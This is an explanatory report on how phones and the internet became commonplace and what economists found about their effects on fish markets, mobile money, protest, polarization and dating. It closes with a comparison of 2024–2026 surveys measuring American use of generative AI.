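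A mobile mast serves everyone within several kilometres, so a company can cover a village without knowing who will become a customer. From the 1990s many governments licensed two or more mobile companies, which competed for customers the state monopoly had ignored. Prepaid credit mattered as much as the radio technology. A landline company has to trust a household to pay its bill, but a company selling prepaid credit doesn't need an address or bank account, and customers can buy a few minutes at a time. In most countries receiving a call costs nothing, so people with no credit can still receive calls. People with very little money would ring and hang up before anyone answered, which let them ask for a call back for free.

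Mobile phones have spread further than internet use in low-income countries. There, 57% of people aged ten or over own a mobile phone, but only 32% of the population uses the internet, compared with 93% in high-income countries, according to IT-Online's *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (2026). About 2 billion people, or 24% of the world's population, remain offline. Because 97% of the world's population has at least 3G coverage, at least seven in every eight people offline could connect where they live if they had a suitable device, the money and a reason to.

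Cost is a large part of why people in poor countries are less likely to be online. InfoCom's *ITU* (2026) reports that a basic mobile data plan costs 1.2% of average income per head in the median country but 6.1% in the median least developed country, and most people in a poor country earn less than the average. Women and rural people are also less likely to be online. People in poor countries who are online use much less data. The average mobile broadband subscription carries 3.4 gigabytes a month in low-income countries and 20 in high-income ones.

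### What made them ordinary

Mobile phones first became more affordable. Motorola's DynaTAC, the first handheld cellphone on general sale, cost $3,995. The average American cellphone bill fell from about $97 a month in late 1987 to $39 in late 1998, according to the industry's own figures. Phone companies also hid much of the cost of a handset by spreading it over a two-year contract.

Early internet users in the United States often paid by the hour. In December 1996 America Online, then the largest provider, moved to a flat $19.95 a month, and so many customers stayed connected that others got busy signals for weeks. Flat fees helped make the internet an everyday utility because households no longer had to think about the cost of each hour online.

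Common standards also helped people take the technology for granted. In 1993 CERN, the European physics laboratory where Tim Berners-Lee invented the web, gave up its rights to the web's software so that anyone could build a browser or a site. Europe's governments and phone companies agreed on a single digital mobile standard, GSM, and the first network using it opened in Finland in 1991. American companies chose competing standards, and until about 2002 their customers generally could not text someone on a different network. The problem had been worse in the early 1900s, when some businesses needed two telephones to reach people on rival networks.

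Bundling spread the technology to people who had never decided to adopt it. Microsoft put a web browser into Windows, which led to an antitrust case against the company in 1998, and laptop makers began including Wi-Fi as standard. Anyone who replaced a broken phone in 2015 probably got a camera, a map and a web browser with the new one.

Finally, new phones became less exciting. The first iPhone had no app store and could not record video, and each of the next few models added something owners would notice on the first day. By the late 2010s, a new phone was usually a slightly better version of the old one. The research firm IDC counted about 1.47 billion smartphones shipped worldwide in 2016 and 1.17 billion in 2023. More people owned a smartphone in 2023 than in 2016, so owners must have been keeping their phones longer. Chips and cameras kept improving, but most people found the phone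 they had good enough.

### One object with many uses

Smartphones kept gaining new uses after their basic design had settled. Apple's App Store opened in July 2008 with about 500 programs, and within a decade it offered around two million. People came to use their phones as bank cards, boarding passes and spirit levels, and to prove their identity to websites. Pew's figure for smartphone ownership, which stayed nearly flat after 2023, does not measure these added uses.

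For some people the phone also replaced the computer. Axios' *Smartphones run this town* (2026) reports that about 12% of households in Jackson County, Missouri, and nearly 19% in neighbouring Wyandotte County, Kansas, had a smartphone but no desktop, laptop or tablet. Nationally, 16% of adults have a smartphone but no home broadband, double the share in 2013. Adults in households earning less than $30,000 a year are about four times as likely to be in this position as those in households earning $100,000 or more. Counts of internet users do not distinguish a student writing an essay on a phone from one writing it on a laptop with broadband.

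Weiser had expected people to use many devices, nearly the opposite of using one device for everything. In his 1991 article, he imagined a room with a hundred or more small "tabs", ten or twenty "pads" and one or two "boards" the size of a blackboard. Nobody would own a particular pad, and people would pick up whichever was nearest, as they do with scrap paper. He and his colleague John Seely Brown later predicted that this kind of computing would overtake the personal computer between about 2005 and 2020 (quoted in *Ubiquitous Computing/ Mark Weiser* on the blog prismspectrum, 2006).

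They were right that much of the machinery would go unnoticed. Homes and cars are full of computers that people rarely think of as computers, and hardly anyone using a phone thinks about the network until the signal drops. But the smartphone itself is a highly personal computer, and its owners notice it a great deal. Just over half of American adults told Pew Research Center in May and June 2026 that they spend too much time on their smartphone, and 45% said they had tried to cut back in the past year.

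The smartphone has become common and familiar, but it has not faded into the background the way Weiser expected. This is partly because many of the companies behind its apps sell advertising and earn more when people keep looking.

### Carr and his critics

In May 2003, Nicholas Carr, then editor-at-large of the *Harvard Business Review*, made a well-known prediction about computing in business. His article in the magazine, *IT Doesn't Matter*, argued that information technology was losing its strategic importance because it had become so powerful and so common. He compared it with railways and electric power, which he called "infrastructural technologies". A company that adopts such a technology early can gain an advantage over its rivals. Once everyone can buy it cheaply, it becomes what Carr called a commodity input, which a firm still needs but which gives it no advantage. He advised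 managers to spend less, let others go first and worry more about breakdowns than about missed opportunities.

*Does IT Matter to Higher Education?* (McCredie, 2003) recounts that the magazine printed more than a dozen letters in reply a month later. In one, Seely Brown, Weiser's old colleague, and the consultant John Hagel agreed that computers alone seldom set a company apart, but thought that the new ways of working computers made possible could. CIO's *Why IT Really Does Matter* argued that managing computers well matters more once everyone has them. *Does Nick Carr Matter?*, a review of Carr's follow-up book in strategy+business, called it "flawed — but right".

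Carr was largely right about the equipment. Amazon began renting out storage and computing power in 2006, charging by use, and many firms that once ran their own servers now buy the same services as their competitors. But cloud computing is an imperfect commodity, because a few large suppliers dominate the business and moving a company's systems from one to another can take years. Amazon and Microsoft have made a great deal of money selling it, which suppliers of a true commodity usually do not.

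His critics were closer to right about what companies could do with it. In 2012 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen compared workplaces in Britain under different owners. Workplaces owned by American multinationals got more output from their computers than those owned by other multinationals, and workplaces that American firms took over also began to get more from theirs. The economists credited American firms' stricter approach to hiring, pay and promotion. Any company could buy the same computers, so the difference came from how firms were run, much as it had with the electric motor.

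Carr's claim was narrow. In Carr's summary, technologies that no longer matter to strategy "may be more essential than ever to society". Electric light, for example, gives a company no edge over its rivals, but the company could hardly open without it.

### Is broadband a regulated utility?

Electricity came under state regulation within about 40 years of Pearl Street. Broadband is now almost as common, but American law has never settled whether it is the same kind of service. The dispute is over which of two terms in the Telecommunications Act of 1996 applies to it. A "telecommunications service" carries information between points the user chooses without changing it, while an "information service" offers the ability to acquire, store or process information. Companies that offer a telecommunications service are common carriers, so they must charge fair and non-discriminatory rates and let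 other networks connect, duties that don't apply to information services.

For most of the time since 1996, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has put broadband in the second category. It moved broadband to the first in 2015 and again in 2024, mainly to impose net neutrality rules, which bar providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. Courts upheld both the 2015 decision and its later reversal because a doctrine called *Chevron* required them to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law it administered. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in June 2024.

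The Sixth Circuit, which heard the challenge to the 2024 rules, therefore had to decide for itself which reading of the law was best. Three judges held on 2 January 2025 (*In re MCP No. 185*) that broadband is an information service, because customers use it to retrieve and work with data, not just to send it. The FCC had argued that a provider is a "dumb pipe" and that the websites at the other end do the processing. Even the rules the court struck down would not have made broadband a utility like electricity, because the FCC had chosen not to control prices.

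The groups defending the rules decided in August 2025 not to appeal to the Supreme Court. According to Free Press' *Public-Interest Groups Decline to Seek Supreme Court Review* (2025), they thought the ruling was badly wrong but did not expect the current Court to be receptive. They turned instead to Congress and the states.

New York had already gone further than the FCC. Its law makes large providers offer broadband to low-income households for no more than $20 a month. In January 2025, AT&T stopped selling home internet there in protest, and the Supreme Court later declined to hear the industry's challenge. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Fixed Wireless Back in New York* (2026), AT&T had returned by July 2026, and no other state had a similar law.

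The federal government has since used money to discourage others. In 2021 Congress created a $42 billion programme to extend broadband, much as earlier programmes had extended electricity and the telephone. The programme now requires states to exempt the companies it funds from price controls and net neutrality rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Roth* (2025) reports that the exemption covers all of a company's customers in the state, not just those on the new lines. California dropped a price-cap bill to protect its share of the money. In November 2026 it accepted $1.42 billion but refused to stop enforcing its net neutrality law. UA.News' *California accepts $1.42bn while preserving net neutrality laws* reports that the state will sign no contracts with providers until it and the federal government agree on what the condition means. The federal agency replied that California's letter of reservations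 was not part of the deal.

The industry's victory in court has also made it awkward to argue that the FCC can stop states from regulating broadband prices. *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs* (Cole, 2026) reports that a cable trade group maintains this position. But an appeals court upheld New York's law in 2024 partly because an agency with no power to set those prices itself could not forbid a state to do so. Law360's *Bid For FCC Preemption 'Dead On Arrival,' Minn. City Says* describes a dispute in which a Minneapolis suburb used similar reasoning against a broadband provider in 2026.

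Landline telephone service, meanwhile, is losing some of its protection. Hearn reports in *FCC Backs AT&T in Regulatory Battle with California over Aging Copper Networks* that the FCC announced on 20 November 2026 that it had overridden parts of California's rules requiring AT&T to provide basic telephone service, so that the company could retire its copper lines in certain areas. California may challenge the order in court. No general federal rule requires anyone to offer households in those areas broadband instead.

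## What phones and the internet did to markets, politics and couples

By 2019 only 4% of American adults had no cellphone, and they tended to be older, so comparing them with phone owners would reveal little about the effects of phones. Many of the best studies of those effects therefore come from places where a network reached one district years before the next. If something changes in each district only when the network arrives there, the network is the most likely cause. Economists call this method difference in differences.

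### Sardines in Kerala

In the mid-1990s, fishermen off northern Kerala, in south-west India, could not find out sardine prices on other beaches. Most beach markets opened only from 5 to 8 in the morning and nobody could afford to store fish, so a fisherman could try only one market a day and nearly always chose his local one. In *The Digital Provide*, Jensen (2007) describes how, on 14 January 1997, eleven fishermen at Badagara found no buyers and dumped their catch in the sea. Within 15 kilometres, 27 buyers were about to go home without fish, at markets where sardines cost nearly 10 rupees a kilogram. Choosing the wrong beach cost a fisherman with an average catch as much as 3,400 rupees (about $94) in lost sales.

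Mobile service reached one stretch of this coast in January 1997, a second in July 1998 and a third in May 2000. The towers stood in coastal cities, and their signal carried about 25 kilometres out to sea, far enough to cover much of the fishing ground. Jensen's team interviewed 300 fishing crews at 15 markets every week from September 1996 to May 2001.

After phones arrived in the first region, the average gap between its most expensive and cheapest markets fell by 5.74 rupees a kilogram, from 7.60 to 1.86. Over the same months, the gap in the second region, which still had no service, fell by 0.89. The difference between the two falls, 4.85 rupees, is probably the effect of the phones. Jensen's own estimates, which account for weather and fuel prices and cover the arrival of phones in all three regions, range from 4.7 to 5.8 rupees.

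Fishermen with phones rang several buyers from the boat and agreed a price before landing. Every crew had sold in its home area before phones arrived, but afterwards 30 to 40% sold elsewhere on a given day. The share of crews unable to sell their catch fell from 5–8% to zero. Fishermen's profits rose by about 8% and shoppers paid about 4% less. When fish were plentiful, boats with phones went to other beaches, so crews without phones also earned more, though their gain was about half that of phone users.

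Prices converged within weeks of each launch. At that time fewer than 5% of the population had a mobile phone, but most of the fishing boats had one within months. The share of boats with a phone eventually reached 60 to 75%.

Something else might have changed on the same three dates, but no likely candidate is obvious. A more serious question is whether the result holds elsewhere. Jensen noted that price information would not help a fisherman who owed money to a buyer and had to sell to him, and reported that crews in his region faced no such restriction. For *On the Importance of Price Information to Fishers and to Economists*, Srinivasan and Burrell (2015) interviewed 80 people in Kerala's fish trade in 2012 to find out why these crews were free to choose their buyers. They accepted Jensen's result on prices but traced the crews' freedom to earlier politics. Fishermen's societies, some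 of them run by the government, had invested in equipment and organised the auctions, which weakened the old buyers' control. Geography also helped the crews Jensen studied. In southern Kerala the surf is rough and many landing places are dangerous in the monsoon, so a good price on another beach may be no use.

Evidence from other markets is mixed. The economist Jenny Aker found in 2010 that mobile phones reduced differences in grain prices between markets in Niger by 10 to 16%, a much smaller effect than in Kerala. In an experiment published in 2012, Marcel Fafchamps and Bart Minten texted crop prices to farmers in the Indian state of Maharashtra and found no significant effect on the prices the farmers got. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Whatever happened to the price of fish?* criticizes policymakers for still relying on Jensen's figures when newer and more local research is available.

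### The boat builders

The phones had a second, slower and deeper effect in Kerala. Once fishermen were landing at other beaches, they saw other villages' boats and talked to their owners. Jensen and the economist Nolan Miller tracked the effect on boat builders by taking a census of firms in two districts twice a year from January 1998 to January 2004. A World Bank blog post describes their findings.

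At the start there were 143 boat-building firms with an average of 2.2 workers each. Most villages had one builder, who sold to nearly everyone there. Boats differed little in price but a lot in quality, with the best lasting three or four years longer than the worst. A fisherman could not judge a boat's quality by looking at it, so he bought from the builder he knew.

After phones arrived, the number of boat-building firms fell from 59 to 23 in one region and from 48 to 19 in another. It did not change in the region that still had no phones. Firms that built short-lived boats were the most likely to close. The surviving firms grew to an average of five workers, more than any firm had employed at the start, and divided up the work, so a typical worker did about three of the eleven main tasks instead of seven or eight. Together the firms built about as many boats as before with 28 to 40% fewer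 workers. Boats cost 12% more but lasted 31% longer, so each year of use became about 15% cheaper.

The study's evidence is weakest on whether fishermen switched to boat builders in other villages. They buy boats so rarely that the survey could not show this, although the rest of the evidence fits. The study also has little information about what happened to workers at the firms that closed.

### Mobile money in Kenya

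In March 2007 the phone company Safaricom launched M-PESA, a Kenyan service that lets people hold money on a mobile phone and send it by text message. Customers deposit and withdraw cash through agents, many of them shopkeepers. Within ten years the service had 110,000 agents, compared with 2,700 cash machines in the country. By then, at least one person in 96% of households used mobile money.

Kenyans already relied on relatives and friends in bad times, and the mobile money service M-PESA made it much easier for them to send help. In *Risk Sharing and Transactions Costs* (2014), the economists William Jack and Tavneet Suri followed a group of households as the share using M-PESA rose from 43% to 70%. They found that a setback such as illness or a lost harvest cut spending by 7% in households without M-PESA but did not reduce it in households that used the service. Users received more money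 after a setback, and from more people. Alinaghi (2019), in *Mobile money, risk sharing, and transaction costs*, reworked the analysis and got much the same results.

Suri and Jack's later and better-known estimate, from *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (2016), is that M-PESA had lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of those in Kenya, out of extreme poverty. They compared how households were living in 2014 by how many agents had opened within a kilometre of them between 2008 and 2010. Among households headed by women, those that gained six agents were consuming about 18.5% more per person than those that gained none, and their rate of extreme poverty was about 9 percentage points lower. The average rate for the whole sample was 43%. They also estimated that 185,000 women had moved into business or retail as their main work, often from farming.

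Suri and Jack extrapolated the figure of 194,000 by applying their estimate to the average change in agent numbers and scaling it up to the whole country. It is based on the 1,608 households that remained after the researchers stopped surveying Nairobi and 35% of households elsewhere dropped out. The benefit was also uneven. When they measured growth in consumption since 2008, it was faster near new agents only for households headed by women. For those headed by men, it was slightly slower, if anything.

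Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere attacked nearly every part of Suri and Jack's study in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?* (2019). They said that it had no control group, which is too harsh, since households that gained few agents served as one. They also suggested that agents set up where people were already getting richer. Suri and Jack had anticipated this objection. They used only the agents' early growth, before competition made locations more strategic, and showed that this growth was unrelated to households' earlier circumstances, as far as they could measure them.

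Other criticisms are harder to dismiss. A woman who opens a stall may take customers from the stall next door, and Bateman and colleagues argue that the gain to the poor as a whole could then be close to zero. If the people who lost business lived near the same agents, the survey would have picked up some of their losses, but if they lived further away, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit. The critics also point to debt, because a household living on credit can consume more for a while without being better off. M-PESA's partner service M-Shwari offers instant loans, and some young Kenyans borrow through their phones to gamble. But Suri and Jack found higher savings where agents had multiplied, so debt is unlikely to explain the whole effect. The critics' remaining point, that about 46% of small Kenyan businesses close within a year, matters less than it seems, because a family whose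 stall had failed by 2014 would already have been consuming less when interviewed.

In a newer experiment, reported in *Is Mobile Money Changing Rural Africa?*, Batista and Vicente (2025) brought mobile money to randomly chosen villages in Mozambique that had never had it, so the results don't depend on where agents choose to set up. More people then left those villages and the households there did less farming, but they received more money from migrants and were better off, especially after floods. M-PESA had seemed to help families cope with staying poor on the land, but in Mozambique mobile money helped some people leave.

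### Trust and protest

Third-generation (3G) networks made it practical to read the news and watch video on a phone. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, used surveys of 840,537 people to track how opinion changed as 3G coverage grew in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. On average, going from no 3G to full coverage lowered the share of people with confidence in their national government by about six percentage points.

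Where governments censored the internet, 3G did not reduce approval of government. Where the internet was free but newspapers and television were not, the fall in approval was larger than average, presumably because more of what people found on their phones was new to them. In the few countries with the least corruption, approval rose. Guriev and colleagues conclude that 3G exposed real corruption. After events such as the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak about companies in tax havens, people in regions with 3G came to see their governments as more corrupt.

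In Europe this cost governing parties votes. The gains went to populists who opposed the whole political establishment, while other opposition parties gained nothing.

Phone companies build first where they expect to make money, so regions that got 3G early may have differed from others in other ways. To account for this, the economists compared each region with its own past and allowed for changes in income. Coverage maps also don't show who owned a smartphone. The finding on censorship has its own weakness, because people in censored countries may be afraid to tell an interviewer what they think of the government, which could hide a real loss of confidence.

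*Liberation Technology* (Manacorda and Tesei, 2020) used maps of mobile coverage and records of protests for all of Africa from 1998 to 2012 to examine whether phones brought people onto the streets. Phones made no difference in ordinary years, but in a downturn, places with a signal had more protests than places without one. When economic growth was four percentage points lower, full coverage was associated with roughly 10% more protests per head.

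A downturn gives people a grievance and leaves them with less to lose by missing a day's work to protest. Manacorda and Tesei think phones made protest during downturns even more likely in two ways. People with phones reacted more strongly to bad economic news, which suggests they were better informed. They were also more likely to join a protest if their neighbours were joining, which suggests phones helped them co-ordinate.

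Frequent lightning damages phone masts and slows the spread of a network for reasons unrelated to politics. Using lightning to predict coverage gave estimates of the effect on protests that were at least as large. Reporting bias could still affect the results, because records of protests come largely from news reports and reporters are more likely to hear of a march in a town with a phone signal. But that bias should inflate the figures in both good and bad years, and there was no effect in good years.

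Events in Nepal in September 2025 were similar in several ways. Young people were angry about corruption and short of work when the government blocked 26 social media platforms. Mass protests followed within days and the prime minister resigned. Protesters then used Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, to debate who should replace him. No single case can show what would have happened without phones, and in Nepal the block was itself one of the protesters' grievances.

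### American polarization

As hostility between American Democrats and Republicans has grown, political polarization has increased more among older people, who were much less likely to be online, than among younger adults. *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2017) combined eight measures of polarization, using national election surveys that began before most Americans were online. The combined index and seven of the eight measures rose more among people over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39. An earlier version of the study found that the increase between 1996 and 2012 was six times as large among the older group, according to *Don’t blame the web for the growing political divide*, a summary from SIEPR, Stanford's economic research institute.

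In *A note on internet use and the 2016 U.S. presidential election outcome* (2018), the same economists found that Donald Trump's party did at least as well in 2016 as in earlier elections among the groups least active online.

The chief weakness of comparing age groups is that the internet can also affect people who don't use it. A retired man who has never been online may watch a cable channel that takes its stories from Twitter, or argue with a daughter who spends her evenings on Facebook. Gentzkow concedes this, and also concedes that the internet might have polarized the young while something else polarized the old. In a summary of the research, Boxell and colleagues reply that the indirect effects would have to be very large relative to the direct one for the internet to be the main cause of polarization.

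Later research has complicated these findings. Nikita Melnikov, one of the economists behind the 3G study, found in 2021 that American voters did move apart after 3G reached their area, but that active social media users in both parties drifted towards the Democrats while less active users drifted towards the Republicans. Researchers comparing internet users with non-users could misread such a pattern. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* reports that most studies link digital media with more polarization. In its smaller group of studies designed to test cause and effect, both social media and general internet use increased polarization in established democracies.

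Experiments that take social media away have found weaker effects. Academics and researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, paid people to leave one of the two platforms for six weeks before the 2020 American election. About 35,000 people took part, and the team reported in 2024 that leaving had almost no effect on polarization. Six weeks may be too short to undo years of habit, and those who left still lived among people who had stayed.

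International comparisons also count against the internet as the main cause of polarization. In a 2024 study, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro tracked hostility between parties in twelve rich countries over four decades. Hostility grew fastest in the United States but fell in six of the others, including Britain, Germany and Japan, where people also took up the internet. The internet may well have added to American polarization, but if it were the main driver, it should have had a similar effect elsewhere.

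### How couples meet

The home telephone mostly helped people keep in touch with those they already knew, whereas online dating introduces strangers and has greatly changed how couples meet since the 1990s.

Michael Rosenfeld, Reuben Thomas and Sonia Hausen documented it in *Disintermediating your friends* (2019). Disintermediating means cutting out the go-between. They used national surveys of about 4,000 adults in 2009 and about 3,500 in 2017, which asked Americans how they had met their partner. The table gives their figures for heterosexual couples by the year they met.

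| Way of meeting | Met in 1995 | Met in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Online | 2% | 39% |
| Through friends | 33% | 20% |
| Through or as co-workers | 19% | 11% |
| Through family | 15% | 7% |
| In a bar or restaurant | 19% | 27% |

Meeting online overtook meeting through friends in about 2013. Among same-sex couples who met in 2017, about 65% met online. The rise in couples meeting in bars and restaurants comes entirely from couples who first made contact online and then arranged to meet for a drink. These couples count in both categories.

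Same-sex couples probably took up meeting online sooner and at higher rates because they had more to gain. A gay man in a small town may know of few possible partners, and his friends and relatives may not know any. His difficulty resembles that of a fisherman at sea who cannot see the other beaches. The old ways of searching worked better for heterosexual people in their twenties, who were surrounded by others their own age.

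These surveys show a change but cannot prove what caused it, because there is no similar America without the internet to compare against. Meeting through friends might have declined anyway. The surveys also rely on people's memories, and only a few dozen people in a sample this size will have met their partner in any one year, so the figure for 2017 alone is less reliable than the trend. But meeting through friends had been growing more common for decades until about 1995, and it is hard to name anything other than the internet that would have reversed this so quickly.

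The researchers interviewed the 2017 group again in 2020 and 2022. Because these waves followed the same people, they are better for tracking which couples stayed together than for estimating how today's couples meet. A July 2022 Pew survey found that 10% of Americans with a partner, and 20% of those under 30, had met that partner on a dating site or app. These figures are lower than Rosenfeld's partly because they include couples who met decades ago, and partly because they exclude couples who met online in other ways, such as through social media or games.

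Friends and relatives tend to introduce people to others like themselves. Thomas reported in 2020 that couples who met online were more likely to differ in race, religion and education, though they were closer in age. If that holds up, online dating is slowly changing which families become related.

The internet seems to have had less influence on how relationships turn out. Rosenfeld found in 2017 that couples who had met online were no more likely to break up than others, and that heterosexual couples who had met online married sooner. Marta Kowal and co-authors surveyed 6,646 people in 50 countries and reported in 2025 that those who had met their partner online were slightly less satisfied with the relationship. However, people who look for partners online may differ from others to begin with.

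### Structure, speed and no clear effect

Phones and the internet changed social structure in some of these cases and made existing patterns faster or stronger in others. In the rest, nobody has shown a clear effect. The table also gives the stage of adoption at which each effect appeared.

| Finding | Kind of effect | Stage of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Kerala's separate fish markets became one | Changed structure | Within weeks of service, with most boats soon connected but under 5% of the public |
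| In the parts of Kerala that got phones, most boat builders closed and the rest specialised | Changed structure | Over the next few years |
| American couples stopped relying on friends to meet | Changed structure | Online overtook friends about 2013, when half of adults had a smartphone |
| Kenyan relatives sent more help in bad times | Changed speed | As use rose from 43% to 70% of households |
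| More people left Mozambican villages | Changed speed | Soon after mobile money arrived |
| African downturns led to more protests | Changed speed | While coverage was still spreading |
| People lost confidence in corrupt governments | Changed speed | 2008 to 2017, as the share of the world online roughly doubled |
| American parties grew more hostile | No clear effect | Growth was greatest among those least online |
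| American couples stayed together or broke up | No clear effect | Meeting online was already common |

Several of these cases could count as changes in structure rather than faster versions of old habits. Mozambican villagers were moving to towns before they had mobile money, but if enough of them leave, the villages themselves will change. Kenya's 185,000 new businesswomen would be a change in structure if critics are wrong that they displaced other traders. European voters have always punished governments they think corrupt, but they used to do it by voting for the mainstream opposition. If populist parties keep the votes they gained, the party system will have changed.

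The Kerala results also complicate the argument that a technology has to become ordinary before it changes much. In 2000, mobile phones were still rare in Kerala, except on fishing boats and among fish buyers. They could still change the sardine market because it involves only a few hundred people, and nearly all of them had a reason to buy a phone at once. Someone looking for a partner needs to reach many more people. Dating websites existed in 1995, but a person who joined one then would have found few people nearby to write to, and meeting through friends remained more common than meeting online for almost twenty years.

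## How far AI has spread, November 2022 to late 2026

ChatGPT could spread without first building a large user base because a chatbot, unlike a dating website, is just as useful to someone whose friends don't use it. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* reports that by August 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's release, 60.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images, sound or video on request. It also reports that 40.5% of those with jobs used it for work, but that AI use took up only 5.3% of all working hours. People who disagree about how fast AI is spreading are often looking at different figures among these three.

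### The Real-Time Population Survey

The tracker reports a survey that the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have run about every three months since August 2024. Each time, they recruit around 5,000 people from a commercial online panel of about 15 million (*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, 2024). Because the panel is not a random sample of Americans, they invite people in set proportions by age, sex, education and income, then weight the answers to match the Current Population Survey, the government survey used to calculate the official unemployment rate. They drop anyone who rushes through the questions or won't promise to answer carefully.

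Weighting can make up for a shortage of young people or plumbers, but not for a trait that panel members share, and people who fill in online surveys may be more willing than others to try a chatbot. To check, the economists asked a different online panel the same questions in December 2024 and got very similar answers. Their results also agreed with surveys that included people without internet access.

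The economists deliberately copied their wording from the Current Population Survey, which in October 1984 asked workers whether they directly used a computer for their job. The economists now ask, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?"

### Faster than the computer and the internet

In 1984, three years after IBM launched its personal computer, 25% of American workers used a computer at work. Bick and colleagues estimated that about 27% used generative AI at work in late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, so AI had spread through workplaces at roughly the same pace as the computer. AI had spread much faster than the computer if use at home is also counted. Delcid, Gao and Jeon (2024) reported in the *Harvard Crimson* that 39.4% of working-age adults used AI after two years, while the internet had reached 20% after two years and the personal computer 20% after three. Bick and colleagues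 have since raised their estimate of overall use in late 2024 to 45%.

The gap between AI use and computer use at work then widened, because AI use grew faster. It rose from 33% to 45% in less than two years. Computer use at work took five years to rise from 25% to 37%, according to figures the economist Alan Krueger published in 1993.

Half of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI by spring 2025, about two and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. Among all adults, the share was just short of half in early 2026, after a little over three years. The smartphone took about six years to reach half of adults and the internet seven. These comparisons depend on the starting date chosen for each technology. OpenAI began selling programmers access to GPT-3, an earlier language model, in June 2020, and counting from then would put AI roughly level with the smartphone. ChatGPT's release is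 the fairer starting point because few non-programmers could have used GPT-3 at first.

A more serious weakness of the comparison is that a worker who reports using AI may have opened a free website only twice. A worker who used a computer in 1984 probably did so most days, on a machine the employer had bought for thousands of dollars.

### Did work use stop growing in 2026?

The table combines the tracker's figures for August 2026 with three of the economists' data series: *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, *Adoption Rate for Work* and *Time Savings*. The last column is the share of all working hours that people think AI saved them.

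| Survey round | Any use, ages 18–64 | Use for work, employed adults | Work hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 44.6% | 33.3% | – |
| Q4 2024 | 46.3% | 31.0% | 1.4% |
| Q1 2025 | 48.0% | 32.7% | 1.6% |
| Q2 2025 | 51.9% | 35.1% | 1.8% |
| Q3 2025 | 54.5% | 37.4% | 1.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 55.9% | 40.7% | 2.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 57.9% | 43.4% | 2.2% |
| Q2 2026 | 61.8% | 45.2% | 2.2% |
| August 2026 | 60.8% | 40.5% | 2.1% |

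Work use kept rising, from 43% in early 2026 to 45.2% in May, then fell in August to about its level of the previous November. Each survey round includes about 3,500 workers, so chance differences in who answers should shift the gap between two rounds by no more than about 2.3 percentage points 95% of the time. The fall was twice that, so chance alone is a weak explanation, even though this calculation leaves out some error from weighting. A seasonal dip isn't an obvious explanation either, since the figure rose between May and August 2025.

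Other sources give some support for a real slowdown. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, updated in November 2026, compares several surveys. It reports that use of AI at work has fallen in one by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues, though Gallup's figures were still rising in the spring. The lab also reports what senior executives in seven countries said between May and July. On balance, only 4% of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some within three years, and executives in most of the countries forecast that use of generative AI would fall.

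Use of AI at work was lower in August than in January, but one low reading doesn't establish a ceiling. American internet use also stalled for a few years before it rose again. Overall use of AI barely changed in August, so any decline was mostly confined to work. But another survey round or two with low work use would be hard to dismiss.

### Why other surveys give other numbers

Gallup found that 52% of American workers used AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, as Semafor reported. That is seven points more than Bick and colleagues found in May, mostly because of differences in what counts as use. Gallup's answer options range from "daily" to "less than once per year" and "never", according to eMarketer's *Frequency of AI Use Among US Employees, Q2 2023-Q3 2025* (2025). The 52% includes everyone who uses AI at least a few times a year, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) explains.

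The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) puts the share even higher, at 55%, based on a March 2026 survey. But the bureau asked about 11 separate tasks, and people tend to remember more when someone reads them a list. The bureau also gave voice recognition and machine learning as examples of AI, which Bick and colleagues' definition would mostly exclude.

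Estimates differ much less when surveys ask how often people use AI. Among the 55% of workers in the Census Bureau's figure, 70% had used AI in the past week and 24% had used it every day, or about 39% and 13% of all workers. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports weekly use of 39% in Bick and colleagues' survey for the second quarter of 2026. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports daily use of 12% in the same survey for November 2025.

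| Survey of workers | Any use for work | Weekly | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues, Q2 2026 | 45% | 39% | 12% (November 2025) |
| Gallup, Q2 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% |
| Census Bureau, March 2026 | 55% | about 39% | about 13% |

Gallup's weekly figure is lower because it requires use a few times a week, not just once. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), based on a sample of 1,090 adults, found that 23% of people used AI professionally every day in November 2025, nearly double the figures in the other polls.

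Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in the summer of 2024. The economists found 58% for the same quarter, but they leave out people over 64 and count tools other than chatbots. People aged 65 or over make up a little under a quarter of American adults, so the two surveys agree if about one in five people that age uses chatbots.

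Polls of weekly use are further apart. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) reports that 50% of adults in a March 2026 poll for the research group Epoch AI had used an AI service in the past week. Edison Research put the figure at 65% in May, according to PPC Land. Both firms used panels recruited by random sampling, and use is very unlikely to have grown by 15 points in two months. Part of the gap may come from Google's Gemini, whose weekly share in Edison's data rose from 25% to 38% between February and May. Google has built Gemini into products people already had, so respondents may differ over whether they have "used" it.

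Pew found that 24% of adults used chatbots every day in February 2026. The growth of such heavy use is harder to measure because pollsters sometimes change their questions. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) explains that from October the highest answer people can choose is "5 or more days", and warns that such changes may affect how people report their use.

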